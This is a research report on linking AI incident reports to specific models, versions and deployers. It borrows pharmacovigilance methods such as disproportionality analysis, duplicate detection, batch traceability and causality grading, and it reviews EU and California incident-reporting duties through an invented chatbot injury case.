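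These shares come from figures OpenAI published for successive models in ChatGPT (GPT-4o, the first GPT-5, and an updated GPT-5). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the first GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 77% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the updated version in 91%. But OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The figure of 4 million harmful conversations could therefore be much too high. The ratio of 0.56 could still be right if the tests inflate every model's error rate by the same factor.

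Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that the updated GPT-5 gave 87% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, but clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI found 52% fewer.

Extending the figures to other companies is also risky. Google's Gemini was the second most popular chatbot, but Google had not published the share of its users who had such conversations. Character.AI's chatbots tend to agree with users and are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported deaths. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so a mistake about the other chatbots mattered more in 2025.

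The following table shows how much these assumptions matter. The last three rows are illustrations, and rows that treat other chatbots separately give them a third of the 2025 conversations:

| Assumption | Bad replies in 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test results apply to all chatbots | 33% | 0.56 |
| All chatbots gave 52% fewer bad replies from August | 43% | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's test results apply to ChatGPT, and other chatbots didn't improve | 42% | 0.70 |
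| ChatGPT gave 52% fewer bad replies from August, and other chatbots didn't improve | 48% | 0.81 |

Harm per conversation falls in every row, but by very different amounts. All four rows assume that GPT-4o's error rate applied throughout 2024, because OpenAI published no comparable figures for earlier models.

Mengesha and colleagues gave "Mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. To calculate these probabilities, they judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within roughly those limits and classified each result.

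The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which harm per conversation fell, because the framework makes a deduction when draws disagree about the direction. With the rounded estimates, harm fell by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rose by that much in 14%. The framework subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the remaining 69% or so (calculated before rounding) as classifiable. Dividing that 69% in the proportion 82 to 14 gives about 59% for "Mitigating" and 10% for "Escalating", close to the published figures.

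These probabilities depend on the researchers' judgement of how wrong each estimate could be. The computer also draws errors in harm and exposure independently, although here an error in the number of users would affect both equally. "Mitigating" is a reasonable best guess, but the decimal place in 58.6% means little.

### Comparing the mix of harms

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. One response is disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms reported for one product with the mix reported for all others. Here is an invented example for models:

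| | Self-harm incidents | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Tern | *a* = 20 | *b* = 80 |
| All other models | *c* = 50 | *d* = 850 |

The reporting odds ratio, or ROR, is:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*

For Tern this is (20 × 850) / (80 × 50), or 4.25, so the odds that a recorded incident concerns self-harm are 4.25 times as high for Tern as for the other models. A related measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares shares instead of odds. Self-harm makes up 20% of Tern's incidents and 5.6% of the other models' incidents, so this ratio is 3.6.

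*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*))

For Tern the interval runs from 2.4 to 7.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

This method's advantage is that exposure cancels out. If people used Tern twice as much, in the same ways, both *a* and *b* would double and the ROR would stay at 4.25. The same would happen if journalists became twice as likely to report every kind of harm involving Tern.

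However, the ROR doesn't measure how harmful Tern is. If Corvane fixed half of Tern's other problems, *b* would fall to 40 and the ROR would rise to 8.5, even though Tern had become safer and caused no more self-harm than before. A model that caused ten times as many harms of every kind as the other models would have an ROR of 1.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises against using the method to compare the safety of drugs. It recommends the method for finding possible problems, which experts should then investigate by reading the individual reports. A common rule flags a drug and side effect if there are at least three reports and the whole confidence interval is above 1. Even with no real differences, chance would push the interval above 1 for about 2.5% of pairs, or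 ten out of 400 combinations of model and harm. The muscle-breakdown study guarded against this by requiring more than 100 reports and correcting for the number of drugs tested.

### Publicity, lawsuits and different uses

Publicity biases an ROR when it makes people report one harm more often for one product. It's less of a problem if people report self-harm more readily than other harms for every model, because that tendency cancels out. But after a famous self-harm case involving Tern, reporters may look for more such cases involving Tern and ignore similar ones involving Quill. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar ones. Cutroneo and colleagues describe how, after a manufacturer withdrew one statin (a type of cholesterol drug), reports of muscle breakdown increased for other statins.

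Publicity about other models can hide a real problem with Tern. If newspapers reported another 150 self-harm incidents involving Quill, *c* would rise from 50 to 200 and Tern's ROR would fall from 4.25 to 1.06, even though nothing about Tern had changed. Drug researchers call this masking. They can test for it by removing the heavily publicised products and repeating the calculation.

Plotting reports by date can reveal a jump after a news story. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a statistical model that uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from bursts of attention. But a real increase in harm also makes people search more, so the adjustment could remove part of a true rise.

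Lawsuits can strongly affect reporting. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied reports of bone death in the US drug database. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of mass litigation, had a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 157.9, and lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. When the researchers counted only reports from health professionals, the ROR fell to 6.33. In Canada's database, which recorded less litigation-driven reporting, it was 6.24. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, found an ROR of 579 for bowel disease with isotretinoin, an acne drug, and also suspect that litigation inflated it.

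Families have brought wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies, so the same bias could affect AI incident data. If databases recorded who first made each incident public, researchers could test for this bias as Qi and colleagues did, by recalculating the ROR without the incidents that became public only through a lawsuit.

People also use different models for different things. In drug safety, a diabetes drug may seem to cause pancreatitis because diabetes itself raises the risk. A model that powers many companion apps will similarly have more conversations about self-harm than one that mostly writes code. This could explain the whole of Tern's ROR of 4.25:

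| Use | Self-harm among Tern's incidents | Self-harm among other models' incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All other uses | 2 of 40 (5%) | 44 of 880 (5%) |
| Total | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

Within each use, Tern has the same mix of harms as the other models, so the ROR is 1. The totals differ only because most of Tern's incidents come from companion apps. But comparing models only within one use can hide a real problem, because if every companion app encouraged self-harm, none would stand out. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore prefer to start with the full database and use narrower comparisons as a check.

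### What usage data would a fair comparison need?

To compare Tern 3 with a particular version of Quill, a researcher would need to know how many conversations each version handled per month, including those in other companies' products. Corvane and its rival would have to break these counts down by type of use, and preferably also by country and age group, using the same categories. The researcher would also need an estimate of the share of each version's harms that reach the database, for example from an audit of a random sample of conversations.

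No company in the sources discussed here publishes all this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, covers several of these items, including the amount of usage, its geography, and the number of users of each major product. It found that usage after release was one of the subjects companies were least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, although the index also changed its questions. Partnership on AI now tracks whether 13 developers share usage information, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

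Companies occasionally release usage figures for particular models. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

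Such percentages aren't enough to calculate rates of harm, because they count people, not conversations, and don't show what people used the models for. The people who still used GPT-4o in 2026 had deliberately chosen an older model, some of them for its warmth. They may have used it for emotional support more than the average user did, so a higher rate of self-harm incidents among them wouldn't prove that GPT-4o's replies were worse.

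When companies don't publish usage figures, researchers estimate use from other data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the number of deepfake tools in use from stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like. But star counts can miss heavy use, since one scammer can make thousands of videos with a tool without starring it.

Usage figures for the whole industry are easier to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines user numbers, amounts of text processed and spending into one index, and concludes that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents. But an industry-wide trend doesn't show how individual models compare. Recorded incidents per use would also fall if journalists covered chatbot mistakes less often.

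A company comparing two of its own versions can avoid most of these problems. If Corvane randomly assigned conversations to Tern 3 or Tern 3.1, both versions would receive similar questions from similar people. Corvane could then apply the same test for harmful replies to both sets of logs, without waiting for anyone to report a harm. It would still need many conversations. If the true rates were two and five harms per million conversations, a million conversations with each version would produce about two and five harms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten million with each would produce about 20 and 50.

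## What has public health surveillance learned from the same problem?

Drug regulators have worked for decades with reports much like those in AI incident databases. Several people may report one patient's reaction without knowing exactly which product the patient received. The oldest reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's (WHO) database of suspected drug reactions, date from 1968. Researchers have measured how often the links between these reports are wrong or missing, which few people have done for AI incidents.

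Drug regulators have an advantage because each report must meet a minimum standard. According to *Vigi4Eudra-score*, a report in Europe needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. A general warning that chatbots harm teenagers would fail an equivalent test for AI incidents, so a database with this rule would contain few composite reports.

### Duplicate reports of drug reactions

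The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, a database of suspected reactions to medicines. The database held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), by Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues at the centre. Duplicates arise, for example, when a doctor and a patient both report the same reaction, or when several organisations read about the same patient in a medical journal and each file a report.

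*Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates of how common duplicate reports are. A matching program flagged about 2.5% of reports from 2000 to 2010 as suspected duplicates, but only half of the reports contained enough detail to check. The rate was 11% for reports from published articles and 5% for reports of deaths. It was 9.2% in Korea and 0.8% in Japan.

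A few duplicates can mislead regulators. Common screening methods flag a drug and a reaction on as few as three reports, so one or two duplicates can matter, as a draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) points out. *'Extreme Duplication' in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database* (Hauben, Reich and colleagues, 2007) describes a strong statistical warning about one drug that came mostly from duplicates. The final version of the EMA guideline, *CHMP Guideline on detection and management of duplicate individual cases*, says that duplicates can also hide a problem. Extra reports about other drugs mask it in the same way as publicity about those drugs.

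The Uppsala centre's program, vigiMatch, grew out of work by Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*. He adapted the hit-miss model, which the statisticians Copas and Hilton had introduced in 1990. In this model, a report usually gives the true value of a field, which is a hit. In a miss, a mistake has replaced the true value with a random one, and common values are the likeliest replacements. The odds that two reports describe the same case then change as follows:

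agreement on a value multiplies the odds by (1 − *c*)/*f* + *c*

disagreement multiplies the odds by *c*

Here *f* is the share of all reports with that value, and *c* is the chance that at least one of two reports about the same case contains a miss. If *c* is 0.1, agreement on a drug that appears in a tenth of reports multiplies the odds by 9.1, while agreement on one that appears in one report in 10,000 multiplies them by about 9,000. Any disagreement divides the odds by ten, however rare the drugs are.

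Fellegi and Sunter's method needs an *m* and a *u* for each field, but here *f* comes from counting and only *c* requires known duplicates, which suits a database with few labelled pairs. The first version of vigiMatch was fitted to just 38 groups of known duplicates. In early tests it found 63% of the true duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates.

Some false matches would be hard for anyone to avoid. In Norwegian data, three came from a single dentist, whose reports listed the same drug, reaction and date for different patients. AI incident databases could face a similar problem if one law firm files near-identical complaints for many clients.

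### When a good average hides a bad failure

The older version of vigiMatch calculated *f* from reports worldwide. This worked badly in countries where the common drugs and reactions differ from the global pattern. If a public health programme gives thousands of similar people the same drug in the same week, their reports will share details that are rare worldwide but common locally.

Barrett and colleagues' new version uses each country's own frequencies. It also compares all the dates in a report, including those in the free text, and learns from labelled examples how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. They ran both versions on every pair of reports from three countries, and a doctor checked 15 flagged pairs per version in each:

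| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Removed as duplicates, old version | 5,679 (30%) | 860 (20%) | 28 (3%) |
| Removed as duplicates, new version | 286 (2%) | 120 (3%) | 17 (2%) |
| Correct pairs, old version | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Correct pairs, new version | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

In country A, the old version would have discarded almost a third of the reports, and most of these were probably about separate patients. The sample was only fifteen pairs, so the old version's true precision there could have been as high as about 18%, but that would still be very poor.

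On pairs drawn from the whole database, the new version's precision for drugs was 54%, compared with 41% for the old version. Only 100 pairs were checked for each, so part of that gain could be chance. The new version's precision for vaccines was 92%. Its recall was 80% to 85% for vaccines and 40% to 86% for drugs, depending on which regulator supplied the known duplicates. The old version, used only for drugs, had a recall of 24% to 53%.

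The program reached a precision of 54% in this test even though true duplicates were very rare. It found only one in every 380 million pairs of drug reports. Nobody could reach 100% recall, because national regulators remove identifying details before they send reports to VigiBase, which leaves some known duplicates with too little information to recognise.

AI incident databases could calculate how common each harm is within each type of product, much as vigiMatch now calculates frequencies within each country. Self-harm may be rare across all incidents but common in those involving companion apps, so if two reports about the same companion app both mention it, that is only weak evidence that they describe the same incident.

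They could also copy how the Uppsala Monitoring Centre presents its results. The centre calls flagged reports "suspected" duplicates and lets users turn their removal on or off (*Deduplication through vigiMatch*). It groups reports only if vigiMatch has flagged every pair in the group, the same precaution that RiskNet takes with news stories. It also warns users to be careful with reports from mass treatment programmes, such as those for tuberculosis.

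The accuracy figures themselves don't apply to AI incidents, because drug reports have standard codes for medicines and symptoms, along with the patient's age and sex, and news stories have no such fields.

### Tracing a reaction to a batch

Batch numbers are the closest medical counterpart of model versions. They matter most for biological medicines, which are made from living cells, because batches of the same brand can differ slightly. A brand name is more like a product name such as Ask Brackwell, which can stay the same while the product changes.

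Harm from a drug can be hard to trace when the drug changes but keeps the same name. Between 1998 and 2004, more patients in Europe developed a rare and severe form of anaemia. *Biosimilars 101* recounts how investigators eventually connected the increase to a manufacturing change in Eprex, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production. Identifying the drug responsible took a long time, even though only three such drugs were on the market.

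*Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues, 2019) covers 49,003 European reports from January 2011 to June 2016. The reports identified the product for 96.7% of the suspected biological medicines but gave a batch number for only 20.5%. The share with a batch number ranged from 1.8% for a fertility drug to 69.3% for human antibodies.

Other studies found equally few batch numbers, and some found far fewer brand names. *Poor traceability of biologicals in UK ADR reporting* (Klein, 2020) analysed 6,108 British reports and found a brand name in 38% and a batch number in 15%. In the Netherlands, 76% of reports included a brand name and 5% included a batch number, according to *Biosimilars in Oncology*. In the United States, reports from 2004 to 2010 included a batch number for 24% of suspected biological medicines and 7.4% of conventional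 drugs.

Product identification was 96.7% in Vermeer and colleagues' study but 38% in another. Drug companies received 59% of the reports in Vermeer and colleagues' study, and a company knows its own brands, but that can explain only part of the gap. Even if all those reports named the product, about 92% of the rest would also have had to name it. The two studies probably counted different things as identification, so an AI database that publishes such a figure should say exactly what it counts.

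European law has required brand names and batch numbers in reports on biological medicines since 2012, but the requirement made little difference. Vermeer and colleagues found batch numbers for 29.3% of these medicines in 2011, 11.4% in 2012 and 23.5% in the first half of 2016. Klein found a slight improvement in Britain for batch numbers and none for brand names.

Many batch numbers never reach the person who writes the report. Klein surveyed pharmacists from 40 British hospital organisations. Depending on the stage of treatment, 79% to 91% said their hospitals routinely recorded brand names, but only 38% to 58% said they routinely recorded batch numbers. *Traceability of biologicals* identifies the reporting systems as the weakest link, because people have to copy the details by hand. Companies that want model versions in incident reports would do better to attach them automatically than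 to add another field to a form.

In Vermeer and colleagues' study, patients identified the product slightly more often than health professionals did, at 99.3% against 95.8%. The patients may still have had the package at home, but a customer of Ask Brackwell has no package to check.

Even a few batch numbers can be useful. Suppose ten batches of equal size are on sale and regulators receive 50 reports of a reaction, ten of which include a batch number. If five of those ten are for the same batch, something is probably wrong with it, since a cluster that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If regulators had only ten reports, two of them with batch numbers, the two would match by chance 10% of the time, so a match would be much weaker evidence.

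The same calculation would work for model versions if companies published each version's share of traffic. But it would mislead if people looked up the version only after a newspaper had warned about a particular one.

### Device identifiers and AI in medicine

Medical devices have a more formal system, the unique device identifier. *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* explains that it has two parts, one identifying the manufacturer and product and the other giving production details such as the lot number or expiry date. Ordinary model numbers are less reliable. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* notes that different artificial joints have shared a model number, and that one joint can have several.

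In the United States, reports of device problems go into the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) MAUDE database. According to FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, not all of them include a device identifier, and FDA hasn't validated the identifiers it receives. The public sees only a redacted version. In a commentary reported on by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Tomes urged FDA to stop the redaction so that people could spot dangerous devices sooner. She sells software for analysing device reports, so she has a commercial interest in the change, but her argument seems sound to me.

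MAUDE already contains reports on AI systems. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI-enabled devices. These reports lacked basic facts more often than device reports in general:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
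| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing dates are the most serious gap for anyone trying to identify a software version, because a release history can help only if the date of the event is known.

Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues suggest that the two leading manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 82%.

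Finding these reports is also a linkage problem. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* therefore had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and device name. Subsidiaries and brand names can cause the same trouble in this search as in a search of the AIID.

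Only two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, and both indicated that the device wasn't to blame. Babic and colleagues distinguish between deaths that occur while a device is in use, deaths that the device causes, and deaths that its AI causes. A device can fail because of a sensor or a battery, so identifying the device, even by lot number, doesn't show that its AI caused the failure.

### Suspected, probable and confirmed

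During disease outbreaks, health authorities usually sort cases by how certain each one is. In a food poisoning outbreak, a case might be suspected if someone has the symptoms, probable if that person also ate the contaminated food, and confirmed once a laboratory finds the bacterium. Investigators write these definitions down so that different clinics count cases the same way.

Changing the definition of a case can change the count overnight. For 12 February 2020, China's Hubei province reported 14,840 new cases of COVID-19. Doctors had diagnosed 13,332 of these without a positive laboratory test, a category the province had just begun to include. The jump came mostly from this change rather than from a sudden spread of the virus.

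AI incident databases could grade each attribution in the same way. For example, an attribution could be confirmed if logs or the responsible company support it, probable if indirect evidence clearly favours one candidate, and suspected if the evidence is weaker. Suppose Brackwell has apologised for its chatbot's answer, and Corvane's public release notes show that it began moving customers from Tern 3 to Tern 3.1 on 4 March. Nobody has published any logs. The grades would then be:

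| Level | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Product and deployer: Ask Brackwell, run by Brackwell | Newspaper story and Brackwell's apology | Confirmed |
| Model family and developer: Tern, built by Corvane | Technology site's story, which matches the newspaper's on the chemicals and the night in hospital | Probable |
| Model version: Tern 3 | Release notes, but Brackwell may have been testing 3.1 early | Suspected |
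| Configuration: Brackwell's system prompt, filters and catalogue tool | None | Unknown |
| Exact deployment | Requires both the version and the configuration | Unknown |

A single grade for the whole incident would either hide the firm evidence about Brackwell or exaggerate the weak evidence about Tern 3.

The grades also depend on each other. In the earlier calculation, the two articles had an 89% chance of describing the same event. If the technology site has a 90% chance of being right about Corvane, this evidence gives about an 80% chance that the newspaper's incident involved Corvane. If there is then a 90% chance that Tern 3 was the version in use, the chance that the incident involved Tern 3 is about 72%.

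Whether the product caused the harm is a separate question, for which drug safety has its own scale. The WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala centre, has six categories. In simplified form they are:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it subsides when the patient stops the drug. If necessary, a second exposure brings it back |
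| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the reaction subsides when the patient stops the drug |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could also explain the reaction |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or someone is still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

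The chatbot's role in the injury to Brackwell's customer would be rated "possible" as long as he might have mixed the cleaners without its advice. A rating of "probable" would be reasonable if he had saved a conversation in which he asked what to pour first and then followed the answer. Asking the chatbot the same question again resembles giving a patient a drug a second time, but it shows only whether the chatbot repeats the advice, not what the customer would have done without it.

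The last two categories would be especially useful for AI incidents because an editor could use them to decide which cases to pursue first. An empty version field can mean that nobody has asked Corvane yet or that Corvane no longer has the answer. If Corvane deletes its logs after 30 days, the version used on 2 March is "conditional" until 1 April and may be "unassessable" from then on.

Grading also produces errors, because two experts can put the same case in different categories. AI databases would need written grading criteria and occasional checks by a second editor, as they do for company names.

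### Checking whose records fail to link

Health researchers have learned to check who is missing from their linked data. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) tested the program that joins hospital visits by the same patient in England. The program missed 8.6% of true matches in 1998 and 0.4% in 2015. Missed matches were more common among ethnic minorities, people in deprived areas, foreign patients and people with no fixed address.

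Such gaps can make a group look healthier than it is. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each return to hospital within a year. If the program misses 2% of the return visits in one group and 20% in the other, the recorded rates are 9.8% and 8%. A hospital manager might conclude that the second group needs less follow-up care.

For AI incidents, the equivalent mistake would be to overlook repeat offenders. If a small company's name appears in several alphabets or spellings, a program may treat its third incident as a new company's first. A well-known American company would be much easier to track. Database editors could check for this by sampling reports from each language and type of harm and measuring missed matches separately in each. Overall recall could be 90% even if it were 95% for English-language reports and only 60% for a much smaller number of others.

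Two sets of guidance cover what health researchers should report about record linkage. RECORD, a 2015 checklist for studies that use routine health data, asks them to describe how they linked the records and how they evaluated the quality of the links. It also suggests a flow diagram with the number of people left at each stage. GUILD, published in 2018, covers what each party should tell the next as data pass from the organisation that collects them to the researcher who analyses them. This includes how the identifiers were created and what errors the linkage may have introduced.

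Most of this would be easy to adopt for AI incidents. A flow diagram should show steps like Mengesha and colleagues' reduction of 77 OECD entries to three individual cases. Publishing error rates would be harder, because someone first has to audit a sample. A reader who knows that a third of the developer names are guesses can give less weight to a ranking of companies, although neither set of guidance makes the links themselves more accurate.

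### Waiting for reports or searching for cases

All the databases discussed so far are passive, meaning they depend on someone noticing and reporting a harm. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) works this way and accepts reports from anyone. In active surveillance, investigators search existing records for cases. The FDA's Sentinel system does this with insurance claims and health records. The insurers and health organisations keep the data, run the FDA's queries on their own computers, and return mostly summary results.

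In 1999, 15 reports to VAERS of a dangerous bowel blockage in infants helped persuade American health authorities to suspend the first rotavirus vaccine. The reports gave an early warning, but they couldn't show how common the problem was. For a later rotavirus vaccine, Yih and colleagues (2014) used Sentinel's pilot programme to estimate about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. They could calculate this rate because the records showed how many infants had received the vaccine and which of them later went to hospital.

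A regulator could build something similar for AI. It could send Corvane and its rivals the same query, asking, for example, how many conversations per million contained advice to mix bleach with an acid, broken down by model version. The companies would run the query on their own logs and return only the totals, so no private conversations would leave their computers. This would supply both the exposure and the model version, which news reports can't.

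However, a chatbot's logs rarely show whether anyone was injured. Insurance records can show both a vaccination and a later hospital stay, while Corvane would see only the dangerous answer. Active surveillance of logs could therefore measure dangerous answers quite well, but not poisonings. A company could also define "dangerous answer" narrowly, so someone outside the company would need to check a sample.

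Active surveillance depends on good identifiers too. Eglovitch (2024), in *GAO*, summarises a report by the US Government Accountability Office on the FDA's efforts to build an active surveillance system for medical devices. Two of the main obstacles were a shortage of money and the limited use of device identifiers in electronic health records.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A batch of medicine stays the same after it leaves the factory, apart from damage in storage, whereas a company can change a hosted model overnight. A patient with a bad reaction may still have the box, and the manufacturer must keep samples of the batch. Brackwell's customer can't go back to the 2 March version of Tern 3 unless Corvane has kept it.

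Medical devices are a closer comparison, because many contain software that changes after sale, though few medical products change as often as GPT-4o did. European device rules treat a software version much like a lot number. A minor revision needs a new production identifier, and a change to the software's performance, safety or intended use needs a new device identifier. Physical evidence can also be missing in medicine. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* found that manufacturers often never received the suspect implant and so couldn't examine it.

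Another difference is that regulators can use prescriptions and sales to estimate how many people took a drug, while no comparable public figures exist for most AI models. Such figures are also missing for some medical devices. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined 1,016 reports about magnetic rods for children's spines, but the manufacturer hadn't disclosed how many children had received them. The study estimated 6,000, about half of which was extrapolated, and concluded that the reports represent about one child in six. If the true number were 9,000, they would represent about one in nine. Both ratios assume that every report concerns a different child.

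An AI incident can also involve several companies, such as Brackwell and Corvane, just as many patients take several drugs at once. In European reports, the reporter marks each drug as suspected, interacting or merely taken at the same time. Vermeer and colleagues found one report that listed 84 biological medicines. An AI database could use similar labels to separate a model that may have caused a harm from one that was only part of the same product.

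The WHO's vaccine safety system goes further and classifies reactions by cause: the vaccine itself, a defect in its quality, a mistake in storing or giving it, the patient's anxiety about the injection, or coincidence. Several of these have clear counterparts in the Brackwell case. A weakness shared by all versions of Tern would resemble a property of the vaccine, and a faulty release would resemble a quality defect. A wrong entry in Brackwell's catalogue would be more like a nurse's mistake in giving the vaccine. If the customer had already mixed the cleaners when he opened the chatbot, the timing would be a coincidence.

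I find these replies convincing for faults and accidents, but much less so for deliberate misuse. When a doctor reports a drug reaction, both doctor and patient usually want investigators to find the right product, but someone who clones a voice to commit fraud wants to hide the tool. Better forms and identifiers will help little in such cases unless the tool leaves a detectable mark in its output or its developer finds the misuse in its own logs.

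## What must companies report, and would shared identifiers help?

Brackwell would probably not have to report that its customer spent a night in hospital under any of the new AI laws. Corvane might have to, but only in the European Union and only if Tern is among the most powerful models. The laws mostly cover particular kinds of system or very large harms, so a shop chatbot that injures one person falls outside most of them. Where a law does require a report, linking the incident to a model and deployment depends on whether the company must name the model version, the configuration and the deployer, and whether anyone outside the government can read those details.

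### Two duties in Europe

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Under Article 73, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must report serious incidents to a national authority. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A shopping assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so only Article 55 could apply to the Brackwell case.

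The reporting duty in Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice announcing draft guidance and a reporting form, gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, then postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, the only systems Article 73 covers. Those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

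The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), would still identify systems better than the other AI rules do. It has fields for the provider and for the system's name, software version, batch number and registration number in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The deployer's name appears only if the deployer submits the form or someone mentions it in a description. The form has no field for the configuration, and the field for who was operating the system offers only "Professional user" and "Other".

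The form looks adapted from one for physical products, since it includes the date the "manufacturer" became aware of the problem. This makes the "Model" field ambiguous. It sits next to the catalogue number, so one company might enter the product's model number and another the language model inside it.

Many of the details for Article 55 come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can choose to follow. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, summarises the required contents. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, "the model involved", the evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done and recommends. A later analysis of the causes must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

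"The model involved" could mean Tern or Tern 3. The inputs and safeguards would show part of the configuration, but the list doesn't include the deployer. If Tern has systemic risk and the customer's injury counts as serious harm to health, Corvane would have 15 days to report under the Code, but it could do so without naming Brackwell.

The number of Article 55 reports won't equal the number of incidents, because companies file more than one report on an incident and can also put several similar incidents into one report. A company sends an initial report, an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that takes six months to resolve could produce eight reports. The Commission published a template for them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious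 incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. But act legal points out that the template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The Article 73 form has one, along with a space for the authority's reference number.

The EU already has a better way of naming versions. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025) requires "unique identifier(s)" for the models or model versions the summary covers. If incident reports had to use the same identifiers, the AI Office wouldn't have to guess what a company meant by "Tern". The public still wouldn't see the reports, because the Act doesn't require authorities to publish them.

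### State laws and a federal process

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines mainly by the amount of computing used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the report to identify the model's version, configuration or deployer. It exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

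*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and calls on California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If reports omitted the model version, the state couldn't tell whether three reports from one developer concerned the same faulty release or three different ones.

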